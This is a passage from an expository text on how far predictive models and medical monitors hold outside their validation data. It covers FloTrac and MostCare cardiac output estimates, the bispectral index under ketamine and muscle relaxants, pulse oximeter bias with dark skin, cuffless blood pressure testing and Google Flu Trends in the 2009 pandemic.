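For the third generation of the software, the maker added more patients with wide vessels and high cardiac output to the database. Chin, Kim and colleagues say that these included people with sepsis and liver cirrhosis. Krige and colleagues report that the maker also added new variables to the equation for χ. Because the data and the equation changed together, comparing the old and new versions cannot show which change made the difference.

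The first version recalculated χ only every ten minutes. The fourth generation added a component of χ that adjusts to arterial pressure every 20 seconds, so that the device could track sudden changes in the vessels.

The table lists tests of both generations in patients with shock, critical illness or high vascular resistance. "Same direction" is the *concordance rate*, the share of changes in which the device and the reference both rose or both fell, excluding very small changes. Guessing would score about 50%. *Agreement of minimally invasive pulse wave analysis with pulmonary artery and transpulmonary thermodilution* (Flick, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the results from Slagt and from Metzelder. The other three tests come from *Unreliable Tracking Ability of the Third-Generation FloTrac/Vigileo System for Changes in Stroke Volume* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2015), *Comparison the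 accuracy and trending ability of cardiac index* (Khwannimit and Jomsuriya, 2020), and *Disagreement in cardiac output measurements between fourth-generation FloTrac and critical care ultrasonography* (Kaufmann, Clement and colleagues, 2019).

| Test | Software | Patients | Reference method | Size of mean difference | Percentage error | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slagt 2015 | Third | 20, sepsis | Transpulmonary thermodilution | 0.86 l/min | 48% | Poor to moderate (no rate given) |
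| Metzelder 2011 | Third | 14, critically ill | Transpulmonary thermodilution | 1.00 l/min | 27.9% | Not listed |
| Chin and colleagues | Third | 42, high resistance during keyhole surgery | Ultrasound from the oesophagus | 9.9 ml per beat | 53.8% | 69.2% |
| Khwannimit and Jomsuriya | Fourth | 31, septic shock | Transpulmonary thermodilution | 0.14 l/min per m² | 47.4% | 93.6% |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Fourth | 17, circulatory shock | Ultrasound through the chest | 0.2 l/min | 65.6% | 64.4% |

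Only Metzelder's result is below 30%, largely because the percentage error is calculated relative to mean cardiac output. The standard deviation of the differences in that study was 1.17 litres per minute, not much smaller than the 1.28 in McGee's patients. But a percentage error of 27.9% implies a mean output of about 8.2 litres per minute, compared with 5.9 in McGee's study. At McGee's mean output, Metzelder's differences would have given a percentage error of 39%.

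In Chin's study, surgeons inflated the abdomen with gas and tilted the patient head down, which raises blood pressure and vascular resistance. Average stroke volume, the blood ejected per beat, went from 61 to 57 ml by ultrasound and from 67 to 69 ml on the device. Neither change was statistically significant, but the percentage error rose from 45% to 57%. The device read higher relative to ultrasound when resistance was higher. Earlier studies had found that it read too low in cirrhotic patients with low resistance. Chin and colleagues did not run the older software on the same patients, so their results cannot show whether adding patients with wide vessels made the device less accurate when resistance is high.

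The fourth generation's best result is the 93.6% concordance in septic shock. However, Khwannimit and Jomsuriya took thermodilution measurements only every eight hours, and patients in shock often need a decision within minutes. To test faster changes, they compared FloTrac with PiCCO's continuous reading before and after 56 increases in norepinephrine. The changes correlated at 0.8, a large improvement on the near-zero correlation that Monnet and colleagues had found with older software. But both devices were reading the same pressure wave, and norepinephrine raises pressure directly, so they would still agree if both wrongly registered higher pressure as higher flow. The result is encouraging, but it can't replace thermodilution measurements before and after each dose change.

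Kaufmann and colleagues found much worse agreement in Groningen. But they used ultrasound as the reference and could include only 17 of the 184 patients with shock, partly because many ultrasound images were unusable. The 95% confidence interval for their percentage error was 53% to 77%.

Krige and colleagues tested whether third-generation FloTrac software could predict which patients would respond to fluid. They raised each patient's legs to shift blood towards the heart and recorded the change in cardiac output on FloTrac. They then gave fluid and used FloTrac again to decide whether output had risen by more than 15%. The first change predicted the second well (AUC 0.85), but both were measured with the same device. If rising pressure made FloTrac overestimate flow both times, the error would be counted as a correct prediction.

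### MostCare, which does not use the same database

MostCare also reads the pressure wave from an ordinary arterial catheter, but it doesn't use a regression equation fitted to FloTrac's database. Persona, Valeri and colleagues (2021), in *Cardiac Output Evaluation on Septic Shock Patients*, explain that it divides the area under the first part of each beat's wave by an estimate of how strongly the arteries oppose the flow. It samples the wave 1,000 times a second and derives that estimate from small irregularities caused by pressure waves reflected from the smaller vessels. The method still makes assumptions about what is normal, because one term compares the patient's mean pressure with a fixed expected value.

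Persona and colleagues tested MostCare in 40 patients with septic shock in Padua, with transpulmonary thermodilution as the reference. The percentage error was 22.6% before staff lowered the norepinephrine dose and 27% half an hour later. *Validation of cardiac output from Mostcare compared with a pulmonary artery catheter in septic patients* (Gopal, Pooni and colleagues, 2014) reported a percentage error of 62.5% in 22 patients. The mean difference between the device and the reference was small in both studies, at 0.18 litres per minute or less in Padua and 0.31 in Gopal's patients.

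The difference in reference methods probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Franchi and colleagues (2011, listed by Flick and colleagues) used the same reference method as Gopal, a pulmonary artery catheter, and found a percentage error of 25% for MostCare in 30 septic patients. Persona and colleagues point to two other differences. Franchi chose patients with a stable circulation, and Gopal reported nothing about the quality of the pressure signal.

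The catheter and its tubing can resonate and exaggerate the peaks of the pressure wave, which makes MostCare read too high. Persona and colleagues filtered the signal where they could and excluded 6 of their 50 candidates because it was still distorted. Their favourable result therefore applies only to patients with a clean signal. Requiring a clean signal gives a useful *applicability domain* (the conditions under which users can claim that a model's estimates hold) because staff can check the signal at the bedside by flushing the line, without a reference measurement. But this requirement can exclude many patients. In a study of heart and vascular surgery that Persona and colleagues cite, 31% of patients had this distortion.

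The Padua study can't show much about whether MostCare follows changes in cardiac output, because output changed too little to count in 29 of the 40 patients. The two methods agreed well on about nine of the remaining 11 changes.

### How much of the error belongs to the reference method

When two imperfect methods disagree, the difference contains the errors of both. If those errors are independent, their squares add up:

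(observed percentage error)² = (device's share)² + (reference's share)²

McGee and colleagues use this to defend FloTrac. Thermodilution had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 18% in their patients, or a percentage error of about 36%. Even an accepted continuous method that uses the pulmonary artery catheter had a percentage error of 36% against thermodilution. On these figures, the observed percentage error of 43% implies that FloTrac's own error is √(43² − 36²), or about 24%.

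The defence depends on whether the 18% is the variation between single injections. Staff averaged at least four injections for each measurement. If it is, averaging four injections halves the variation, and the reference's share falls to about 18%. FloTrac's share would then be 39%. McGee and colleagues do not settle which calculation is right, and they acknowledge that a noisy reference could make FloTrac look as reliable as the established catheter method when it isn't.

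Noise in the reference measurement explains very little of Monnet's result. Single injections varied by 6.8%, so the average of three varied by about 4%, and the reference contributed a percentage error of only about 8%. Removing it lowers FloTrac's percentage error from 61% to about 60%. But repeated injections can't reveal an error that affects all of them equally, as when thermodilution always reads 10% high in a certain patient.

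Even this correction is difficult when ultrasound is the reference. Kaufmann and colleagues did not measure how much their ultrasound readings varied on repetition, and they question whether ultrasound and thermodilution are interchangeable. Their percentage error of 65.6% shows that doctors should not swap one method for the other, but not how much of the error comes from FloTrac. Khwannimit and Jomsuriya accept a percentage error of up to 45% instead of 30% because reference methods vary in precision, but the device exceeded that limit too. A higher limit is reasonable when the reference is known to be noisy, but it doesn't make the device's readings more accurate.

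### Missing patients or missing information

FloTrac could fail in sepsis because its first database contained too few patients with wide vessels, in which case more data would fix it. Alternatively, the pressure wave may not contain enough information about blood flow. If two patients have the same wave, age and build but outputs of 5 and 8 litres per minute, the device must show the same number for both, however many patients the maker adds to the database.

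The two explanations are connected. If the wave completely determined cardiac output, an equation with the right form could work in new patients even if the database had few like them. If it doesn't, the estimates shrink towards the database average, which biases them in a group with a different average. Adding the missing patients can therefore correct the average error, but much of the scatter will remain.

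Akiyoshi's 2011 study of liver transplants, another entry in Flick's review, fits this pattern. Transplant patients often have wide vessels and high output. With the first-generation software, the mean difference in 20 patients was 1.73 litres per minute, and with the third generation it was 0.89. The standard deviation of the differences rose from 1.09 to 1.35, but the study was small and the increase may be due to chance.

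Flick and colleagues pooled 92 studies of FloTrac, MostCare and similar devices used without thermodilution calibration. For cardiac output, the percentage error was 44%, with a mean difference of −0.1 litres per minute and limits of agreement from −2.6 to 2.4. A 2010 review of 24 studies found a percentage error of 41%, so new software has brought no visible improvement overall, though the later studies may have included more difficult patients.

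The review also estimates that only about 10% of the variance in the differences lies between studies. Given the limits of agreement, the average error varies from study to study with a standard deviation of about 0.4 litres per minute, compared with about 1.2 for single readings within a study. The average for a new ward would therefore usually be within about 0.8 litres per minute of the reference average, but one patient's reading could easily be off by 2 litres per minute. Moving to a new hospital adds comparatively little to the disagreement already found among patients in the same study.

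Some of the evidence that vascular resistance causes the device's errors is weaker than it looks. Monnet, Chin and Khwannimit all found that the error varied with resistance, but they calculated resistance by dividing blood pressure by the reference measurement of flow. If the reference reads too high, the calculated resistance falls and the device seems to read too low, so some correlation would appear even if the vessels had no effect on the device. Monnet's norepinephrine group is better evidence because doctors used the drug to tighten those patients' vessels.

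Other studies suggest that FloTrac has trouble separating pressure from flow. Eleftheriadis, Galatoudis and colleagues (2009), in *Variations in arterial blood pressure are associated with parallel changes*, found that the device's cardiac output readings rose and fell with blood pressure in 16 bypass patients. *Small changes in the transducer position cause a systematic change in cardiac output readings* reports that moving the pressure sensor up or down by a few centimetres shifts the reading of the fourth-generation software. Moving the sensor changes the recorded pressure but not the patient's blood flow.

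PiCCO's calibration supplies some of the missing information, because one thermodilution measurement shows how pressure relates to flow in that patient. This information goes out of date as the vessels change. Persona and colleagues say that PiCCO's continuous reading agrees better with thermodilution when staff recalibrate it every hour, and that it also needs recalibration after a fluid infusion or a change in vasopressor dose. Each recalibration requires another injection of cold saline through a central venous line, a procedure FloTrac's users hope to avoid.

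## Anaesthesia depth, blood oxygen and cuffless blood pressure: what the validation protocol left out

FloTrac's early tests included few septic patients, although their design did not exclude them. Some validation protocols rule out a condition altogether. For example, researchers who check that volunteers are awake by asking them to respond cannot paralyse them. Safety limits how far researchers may lower a healthy person's blood oxygen, and people who sit quietly through a blood pressure test keep roughly the same pressure throughout.

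### The bispectral index

Anaesthetists try to give enough drug to keep a patient unconscious, but not so much that it delays recovery or lowers blood pressure too far. Kelley (2007), in *Monitoring Consciousness*, a guide from the manufacturer of the best-known monitor, puts the rate of unintended awareness during general anaesthesia at one or two adults per thousand. No instrument measures the depth of unconsciousness directly. The *bispectral index* estimates it from the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the forehead. The index runs from 100 (fully awake) to 0 (a flat EEG), and anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60 during surgery.

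*What does the bispectral EEG index monitor?* (Chan and Gin, 2000) describes how Aspect Medical Systems built the index. The company collected EEGs from about 5,000 people sedated with various anaesthetics. It computed several features of each recording, such as the share of time without electrical activity, the balance between faster and slower waves, and how closely waves of different frequencies are synchronised. It then used regression to combine these features into one number, which it tuned over successive versions to match sedation under isoflurane, sevoflurane, propofol and midazolam.

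Aspect's index originally had a different target. Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2019) report in *Data Driven Investigation of Bispectral Index Algorithm* that the 1992 version predicted whether a patient would move at the surgeon's first cut. Aspect gave up that aim in 1993. Chan and Gin cite experiments on rats in which the dose needed to stop movement was the same with or without a working forebrain. If the same is true of people, an EEG recorded from the forehead contains little information about whether they will move.

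Glass, Bloom and colleagues (1997), in *Bispectral Analysis Measures Sedation and Memory*, tested the bispectral index in 72 healthy volunteers, giving each one rising and falling doses of a single drug. At each dose an observer spoke to the volunteer, then shook or squeezed them if they did not respond. Volunteers who responded to speech counted as conscious. For propofol, isoflurane and midazolam, the index distinguished conscious from unconscious volunteers with a prediction probability of 0.885 to 0.976, where 0.5 is guessing. Half the volunteers were unconscious at an index of 67, and 95% were unconscious at 50.

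The developers had used some of the same recordings to build the version under test, so this was not an external validation. The study also left out ketamine and *muscle relaxants*, drugs that paralyse the muscles without affecting consciousness, although both are common in operating theatres. Ketamine would have been easy to add, but a muscle relaxant would have invalidated the reference method, because an observer who waits for a response will classify a paralysed person as unconscious even if they are fully awake.

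The manufacturer has never published the full formula, so Lee and colleagues reconstructed it from recordings of 5,427 surgical patients in Seoul. Two of the inputs they found help to explain the failures described below:

- The *spectral edge frequency* is the frequency below which 95% of the EEG's power lies.
- *Muscle power* is the strength of the signal between 70 and 110 Hz, which comes mostly from the muscles of the forehead.

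In the reconstruction, the index stays below about 61 if the edge frequency is under 20.2 Hz and muscle power is under 34.2 decibels. If either is higher, the index goes above 61, except when the trace is flat about half the time or more. This rule put 93% of test readings on the correct side of 61, and the full reconstruction differed from the monitor's reading by a median of 4.1 points. The reconstruction is an approximation of the manufacturer's software, fitted at one hospital.

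### What ketamine does to the index

Anaesthetists often add a small dose of ketamine to other anaesthetics to reduce pain after surgery. *Effect of Ketamine on the Bispectral Index* (Linassi, Troyas and colleagues, 2024) describes 14 women having breast cancer surgery in Treviso. While they were unconscious on constant doses of propofol and the painkiller remifentanil, each woman received about 0.57 mg of ketamine per kilogram of body weight.

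The median index was 35.6 before ketamine and peaked at 71.5. It rose above 60 about four minutes after the dose and fell below 60 again at about 45 minutes. For some 40 minutes, the index was therefore in the range that indicates light sedation, although the women had received an additional anaesthetic. An anaesthetist who trusted the number might have given more propofol. Linassi and colleagues warn that too much propofol can suppress the EEG enough to produce flat stretches, which earlier studies have linked to delirium after surgery.

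This happens because the two drugs change the EEG differently. Propofol produces mostly slow waves, along with a rhythm of about 8 to 14 Hz. Ketamine at low concentrations mainly blocks receptors on inhibitory nerve cells, so the cortex becomes more active and its rhythms speed up. The median edge frequency in these women rose from 16.7 to 22.9 Hz, crossing the 20.2 Hz threshold in Lee's reconstruction. Fast rhythms usually indicate light sedation in patients on propofol alone, and the index also scores them as light sedation after ketamine.

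At high concentrations, ketamine also blocks excitatory pathways that normally keep the brain aroused, which produces slow waves. That may be why the index peaked 16 minutes after the ketamine concentration did, when the estimated concentration in the brain had fallen to about a fifth of its maximum. Linassi and colleagues mention the monitor's processing delay as another possible cause, but that delay was about 30 seconds in the studies they cite.

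The trial had no control group, and nobody tested whether the women were unconscious. Linassi and colleagues also excluded 20 women whose ketamine did not wear off while the other doses were constant. The anaesthetists may have thought some of these women were waking up. But controlled studies have found the same rise, including one that gave 0.5 mg/kg of ketamine during propofol anaesthesia. An earlier study found no effect with 0.2 mg/kg, so the applicability domain depends on the dose as well as the drug.

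This is a relation shift, since similar EEG features correspond to a different depth of anaesthesia. As with FloTrac, adding the missing patients to the database might not be enough. The index may need another input, such as the ketamine dose or an EEG feature that distinguishes the effect of ketamine from light sedation. The manufacturer addresses the problem with a warning in Kelley's guide, which advises caution when anaesthetists rely mainly on ketamine for unconsciousness and notes that the drug may raise the index temporarily.

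### What muscle relaxants do to it

Ten volunteers agreed to be paralysed while awake, without anaesthetic. They could communicate through the *isolated forearm technique*, in which a tourniquet keeps the muscle relaxant out of one arm so the hand can move. Two versions of the bispectral index monitor recorded them throughout. The index fell to around 80 almost at once, then dropped sharply several minutes later. The lowest values were 44 and 47, well inside the range used for surgery, and in some volunteers the index stayed below 60 for several minutes.

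Those were the extreme values. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, a Higher Plane of Anesthesia blog post on the experiment, gives a median index of 66 after suxamethonium and 73 after rocuronium, both typical of sedation rather than surgical anaesthesia. It also quotes the researchers as observing that the raw EEG did not change, apart from the loss of muscle signals and eye movements. Chan and Gin had written in 2000 that there had been no case of frank awareness with an index below 50.

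The index fell because some of what it treats as brain activity comes from muscle. Muscle signals start at about 30 Hz and overlap with the fastest EEG waves. One of the index's features is the *relative beta ratio*, the logarithm (base 10) of the power at 30–47 Hz divided by the power at 11–20 Hz. Lee and colleagues cite an approximation by Morimoto for readings above 60:

index = 95 + 20 × relative beta ratio

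Suppose the two bands have equal power in an awake person, so the ratio is 0 and the index is 95. If 90% of the power in the faster band comes from the forehead muscles, paralysis reduces the ratio to log(0.1) = −1 and the index to 75, even though the person's brain activity hasn't changed.

Other manufacturers' monitors have the same fault. *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers* (2023) reports that the Entropy monitor also needs muscle activity to give correct values in awake people. Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2025), in *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block*, replayed EEGs from awake, paralysed people to a third monitor, the Conox. Its consciousness index fell below 60 in 15 of 19 trials. An anaesthetist would therefore gain little reassurance from a second brand of monitor that also gave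 a low reading.

Muscle signals can also make the index too high. At the end of an operation, anaesthetists often give a drug that reverses the relaxant. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of neuromuscular blockade reversal on bispectral index and frontal electromyogram*, randomised patients having gallbladder surgery to one of three reversal drugs and kept the setting for desflurane, the anaesthetic gas, constant. They analysed 57 patients:

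| Reversal drug | Median index before | Median index after | Median muscle power before | Median muscle power after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neostigmine | 41 | 61 | 27 | 40 |
| Sugammadex | 40 | 52 | 26 | 35 |
| Pyridostigmine | 42 | 58 | 27 | 37 |

No patient had an index above 60 before reversal, but 27 of the 57 did afterwards. Median muscle power rose from well below Lee's threshold of 34.2 to just above it in all three groups. Lee's recordings came from the same version of the monitor.

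Kim and colleagues note that the patients might also have become more aroused, because muscles that can stretch and contract again send signals to the brain. They cannot separate this effect from contamination of the EEG with their data. Falling gas concentrations are a less likely explanation, at least in the sugammadex group, where the average exhaled concentration was 3.87% before reversal and 3.84% after. Muscle signals alone can change the index a lot, as the results in awake volunteers show, but this does not rule out some real arousal in Kim's patients.

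Lee and colleagues suggest that an anaesthetist can exclude awareness when the index and muscle power are high and the edge frequency is low. Their data can show how the monitor computes the index, but they cannot support this conclusion because they contain no record of whether any patient was conscious.

According to Kelley's guide, muscle relaxants have little or no effect on the index during stable anaesthesia without muscle interference. This may well be true, since an anaesthetised patient with slack forehead muscles has little muscle signal to lose. But the monitor's most important use is to detect when a paralysed patient has woken up, and that patient has no muscle signal to raise the index.

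There is evidence that the index is useful anyway. Kelley describes a randomised trial in patients at high risk of awareness, in which 2 of 1,225 patients whose anaesthetists aimed for an index of 40 to 60 were aware, compared with 11 of 1,238 in the control group. A larger study of patients who had received relaxants found awareness in 2 of 4,945, compared with 14 of 7,826 in an earlier period. Awareness is rare, so these comparisons rest on few cases, and Kelley was the manufacturer's medical director. The result is still plausible because, with the common anaesthetics, aiming for a low index leads the anaesthetist to give enough drug, even if the index cannot be relied on to detect a patient who has woken up.

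### Pulse oximeters and skin pigmentation

A pulse oximeter estimates *arterial oxygen saturation*, the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen. The reference method is a laboratory analysis of blood drawn from an artery. The oximeter shines red and infrared light through a fingertip. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more red light, so the device compares how much each colour varies with the pulse:

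R = (pulsing part of red / steady part of red) / (pulsing part of infrared / steady part of infrared)

To convert R into a saturation, manufacturers give healthy volunteers air with less and less oxygen, draw arterial blood at each step and fit a curve. A common textbook approximation is saturation = 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.6 gives 95%. Researchers usually stop at a saturation of about 70% for safety, so readings below that are extrapolations.

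Dividing by the steady part does not completely cancel out the effect of skin pigment, although it should cancel out anything that absorbs a constant share of the light. One proposed reason is that the light sources emit a range of wavelengths and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, which shifts the light towards longer wavelengths before it reaches the blood. If this made R too low by 0.1, the oximeter would read 2.5 percentage points too high.

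Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus (2005), in *Effects of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximeter Accuracy at Low Saturation*, lowered volunteers' blood oxygen saturation to between 60% and 70%. In that range, three oximeters overestimated saturation by an average of 3.6 percentage points in people with dark skin and 0.4 in people with light skin.

Hospital records suggest that the error matters in practice. Sjoding and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, looked at patients in Michigan whose oximeters read 92% to 96%, which doctors usually consider acceptable. Arterial blood saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements in Black patients and 3.6% of those in White patients. These figures could differ even if the device worked identically in both groups. If low saturation were more common among the Black patients, a larger share of those with a given reading would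 have low saturation, as in the earlier shrinkage example. The volunteer experiment avoids this problem because the researchers controlled the saturation. The hospital study also used recorded race, which is a crude indicator of skin pigment.

A validation study can miss such an error even if it includes some people with dark skin. The FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, recommended in 2013 that manufacturers test at least ten volunteers, with at least two or 15% of them darkly pigmented, whichever was more. It generally expected a root-mean-square error of no more than 3 points for fingertip oximeters. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points in everyone, with no bias in eight light-skinned volunteers and a bias of 3 points in two dark-skinned ones:

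- Error in the light-skinned group: 2.0
- Error in the dark-skinned group: √(3² + 2²) = 3.6
- Error in all ten: √(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 3.6²) = 2.4

The device passes, although it fails in the group with dark skin.

In a draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025), the FDA proposed raising the recommended number of volunteers to at least 150, which would make separate results for different skin tones much more informative. According to 24x7's *FDA Publishes Draft Guidance to Improve Pulse Oximeters*, manufacturers should assess skin tone by both subjective and objective methods, and those whose devices perform equally well across skin tones can get faster treatment from the agency. The FDA also plans to publish a list of these devices.

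The recommendations are not in force. The Federal Register notice (2025) set a comment deadline of 10 March 2025, and Van Alstin reported in *FDA issues proposed guidance for improving reliability of pulse oximeters* that a final version was due later that year. In April 2026 the FDA still listed the document as a draft, not for implementation. Even a final version would be non-binding, and it would not remove the need to extrapolate at very low saturations.

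### Cuffless blood pressure

Cuffless devices, often watches or wristbands, estimate blood pressure from an optical pulse signal, sometimes together with an electrocardiogram. Arteries become stiffer as the pressure inside them rises, and a pulse wave travels faster along a stiff artery. But stiffness also depends on age and on how tightly the muscle in the artery wall is contracted, so the same signal can go with very different pressures in two people. Many devices therefore start with an ordinary cuff measurement in the person who will wear them. They then add an estimated change to this calibration value:

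estimated pressure = cuff reading at calibration + estimated change since calibration

Now imagine a device that always estimates zero change, so it displays the old cuff reading. Suppose each person's resting systolic pressure (the higher of the two usual numbers) varies from one sitting to the next around their own average, with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg. Both the calibration reading and the later reference reading vary by this amount, so their differences have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) = 7.1 mmHg. The device would meet the main criterion of ISO 81060-2, the international standard for automated cuff devices, which allows a mean difference of up to 5 mmHg and a standard deviation of up to 8 mmHg, even though it measures nothing.

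A correlation coefficient would make it look even better. If people's average pressures have a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, the correlation between the display and the reference is 20² / (20² + 5²) = 0.94. All of that correlation comes from the cuff reading, which already separates people with high blood pressure from those without it.

### Testing change within one person

To find out what the sensor contributes, researchers have to change the wearer's blood pressure after calibration and compare the change in the device's reading with the true change. If exercise raises the true pressure by 30 mmHg, a device that only repeats its calibration value will read 30 mmHg too low.

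With several measurements per person, researchers can subtract each person's calibration value and fit a line through zero:

slope = Σ(estimated change × true change) / Σ(true change)²

A slope of 1 means the device follows changes fully on average, and a slope of 0 means it does not follow them. Suppose the true pressure changes by +30, +10 and −20 mmHg, and the device shows +12, +4 and −8. The slope is 560 / 1,400 = 0.4, so the device gets the direction right every time but shows only 40% of each change. It could be useful for spotting large changes, but it would badly underestimate the effect of a new blood pressure drug.

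Testing a cuffless device on one type of blood pressure change is not enough. A model could learn that pressure usually rises with heart rate and do well during exercise without detecting pressure. A drug that widens the arteries can lower pressure while the heart speeds up, but this model would report a rise. A device with a clock could predict the usual fall in pressure at night, but it would be wrong for patients whose pressure stays high, who are the ones doctors particularly want to find.

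The current standards for cuffless devices therefore go beyond a test at rest. IEEE 1708, an engineering standard from 2014 that was amended in 2019, adds measurements after a change in pressure and after some time has passed since calibration. The European Society of Hypertension's 2023 recommendations contain six tests, not all of which apply to every type of device:

- *Static test:* accuracy at rest.
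- *Position test:* whether the device compensates for the height of the arm. Raising the wrist by 20 cm lowers the pressure in its arteries by about 15 mmHg but leaves the pressure at the heart unchanged.
- *Treatment test:* whether it follows the fall in pressure after patients start medication.
- *Awake and asleep test:* whether it follows the change between day and night.
- *Exercise test:* whether it follows a rise.
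- *Recalibration test:* whether it remains accurate until the next cuff calibration is due.

These tests are much harder for manufacturers to run than a seated session in a quiet room. The treatment test takes weeks, and the night-time comparison usually relies on a cuff that may wake the wearer and raise the pressure it is measuring.

In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, whose wristband gave daily blood pressure estimates after a cuff calibration. Whoop had marketed the feature as a wellness product without FDA clearance, but the agency said that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. The American hypertension guideline published that August advised against using cuffless devices for diagnosis or treatment until they become more reliable.

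In September 2025 the FDA cleared a feature on Apple's watches that uses 30 days of pulse signals to warn of possible hypertension. The feature doesn't display a blood pressure value or need calibration with a cuff, so it can't pass a test by repeating an earlier cuff reading. In Apple's validation study, it alerted about 41% of people with hypertension and 8% of those without. The study compared different people, so it does not show whether the signal would track changes in one person's blood pressure during treatment.

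On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its policy on low-risk wellness products, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* (2026). Wearables can now display estimated blood pressure as wellness information if their makers do not offer it for diagnosis or treatment and meet certain other conditions. A manufacturer that meets these conditions can sell the device without first showing the FDA that its readings follow changes in the wearer's blood pressure.

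## A natural experiment: influenza estimated from web searches in the 2009 pandemic

Researchers can raise a volunteer's blood pressure to test a wristband, but they can test a model of influenza in a pandemic only when one occurs. A new strain of the virus caused one in April 2009, five months after Google began publishing estimates of influenza from web searches.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports from thousands of clinics on the share of visits for *influenza-like illness*, meaning fever with a cough or sore throat. It publishes these figures a week or two later. Google Flu Trends estimated the same share with a delay of about a day.

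### How Google built the model

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe a procedure that used no medical knowledge to choose the searches:

1. Take the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and calculate each one's share of all searches, week by week, in each of nine regions.
2. Fit each query on its own to the CDC's figures for 128 weeks between 2003 and 2007, and score it by how well it predicts weeks left out of the fit.
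3. Add up the highest-scoring queries, and keep the number of queries that gives the best predictions. This number was 45.
4. Fit one equation for all regions, where I is the share of visits for influenza-like illness, Q is the combined share of the 45 queries, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

logit(I) = α × logit(Q) + error

All 45 queries concerned influenza, its complications, or related illnesses and remedies. But of the next 55 on the list, 19 had nothing to do with influenza, including some about high school basketball, which Americans play in winter. Adding query 81, "oscar nominations", to the total made predictions much worse.

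Ginsberg and colleagues then tested the model on 42 later weeks, from March 2007 to May 2008. Its estimates correlated with the CDC's figures at 0.97 on average, and at 0.92 or more in every region. This external validation covered another ordinary influenza season. The CDC had supplied no figures for weeks outside the season, so the fitting data contained no summers.

### The pandemic waves of 2009

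The pandemic was a demanding test because Google had fixed the model and was publishing its estimates before anyone knew the official figures. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) compared the original model with an updated one that Google launched in September 2009. Three of the paper's four authors worked at Google and the fourth at the CDC. Errors in the table are root-mean-square, in percentage points of doctor visits.

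| Period | Original: correlation | Original: error | Updated: correlation | Updated: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic (2003 to March 2009) | 0.906 | 0.6 | 0.942 | 0.5 |
| First wave (March to August 2009) | 0.290 | 0.8 | 0.945 | 0.1 |
| Second wave (August to December 2009) | 0.916 | 2.3 | 0.985 | 0.7 |

Google fitted the updated model to data up to 13 September 2009, so its result for the first wave does not test it on new data. Only the later part of the second wave came after that date.

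In the second wave, the original model's correlation was slightly higher than before the pandemic, yet its error was almost four times as large. The estimates rose and fell at the right times and peaked in the right week, but were far too low. Cook and colleagues still conclude that both models performed well during the pandemic.

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) disagree in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. They estimated how much illness to expect at each time of year, then added up the excess over each outbreak. The table gives Google's excess divided by the official excess, so a ratio of 1 would be correct.

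| Outbreak | Model | United States | Mid-Atlantic states | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Original, live | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Spring 2009 | Updated, fitted to that spring | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Autumn 2009 | Updated, live | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Winter 2012–13 | Updated, live | 2.68 | 2.08 | 2.96 |

The original model missed the spring wave almost entirely. In the Mid-Atlantic states, its estimate rose by only about 0.1 points for each one-point rise in the official figures. The ratio for New York City in autumn was good, but the model placed that outbreak three weeks too early.

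The city's figures are the hardest to interpret. The official series counts visits to emergency departments, which the model was not fitted to predict, and Olson and colleagues had to use Google's estimate for the whole state for the original model. Some of the gap may therefore come from these mismatches, which the national comparison does not have.

For the spring wave, Olson and colleagues report a national R² of 0.91, or a correlation of about 0.95, while Cook and colleagues report a correlation of 0.29. The correlations probably differ because Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of intense news coverage, which included the peak in the official figures. Whichever correlation is used, the model's estimates captured only 3% of the excess illness.

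### Too high after the repair

Google had now fitted its model to a pandemic as well as to ordinary seasons, and the model did fairly well for the next two winters. In 2012–13, influenza came early and was moderately severe. At the national peak, 6.1% of doctor visits were for influenza-like illness, but Google's highest estimate was 10.6%, and it came three weeks late. The weekly correlation was again high (R² = 0.90).

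That winter's error was an extreme case of a longer problem. Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* (Martin, Xu and Yasui, 2014) found that Google's estimate was within 10% of the official figure in two of the 29 weeks between 2010 and 2013 when illness was above the CDC's seasonal baseline.

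### Winter, news or the search engine

One explanation is that many of the queries tracked winter rather than influenza. The developers had searched 50 million queries for those that matched 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions), which covered only four winters. Any query that rose and fell with those winters could score well. Priedhorsky, Daughton and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating influenza incidence using search query deceptiveness and generalized ridge regression*, call such queries deceptive because their relation to the disease is coincidental. The test on 2007–08 could not reveal them because that season's influenza also came in winter.

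A query about illness may not track influenza itself. In the original model, 76% of the search volume concerned antibiotics, complications such as pneumonia, or related diseases such as strep throat, and other winter infections also prompt such searches. Cook and colleagues found that searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to match the official figures through the pandemic, while searches for symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia fell well short of them.

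However, the original model tracked more than the time of year, since its estimates peaked with the epidemic in October 2009, well before the usual winter peak. The estimates were still much too low that autumn, when the normal reporting season had begun, so the unusual timing of the first wave cannot fully explain the error. The new virus mostly infected younger people, who may have had fewer complications to look up.

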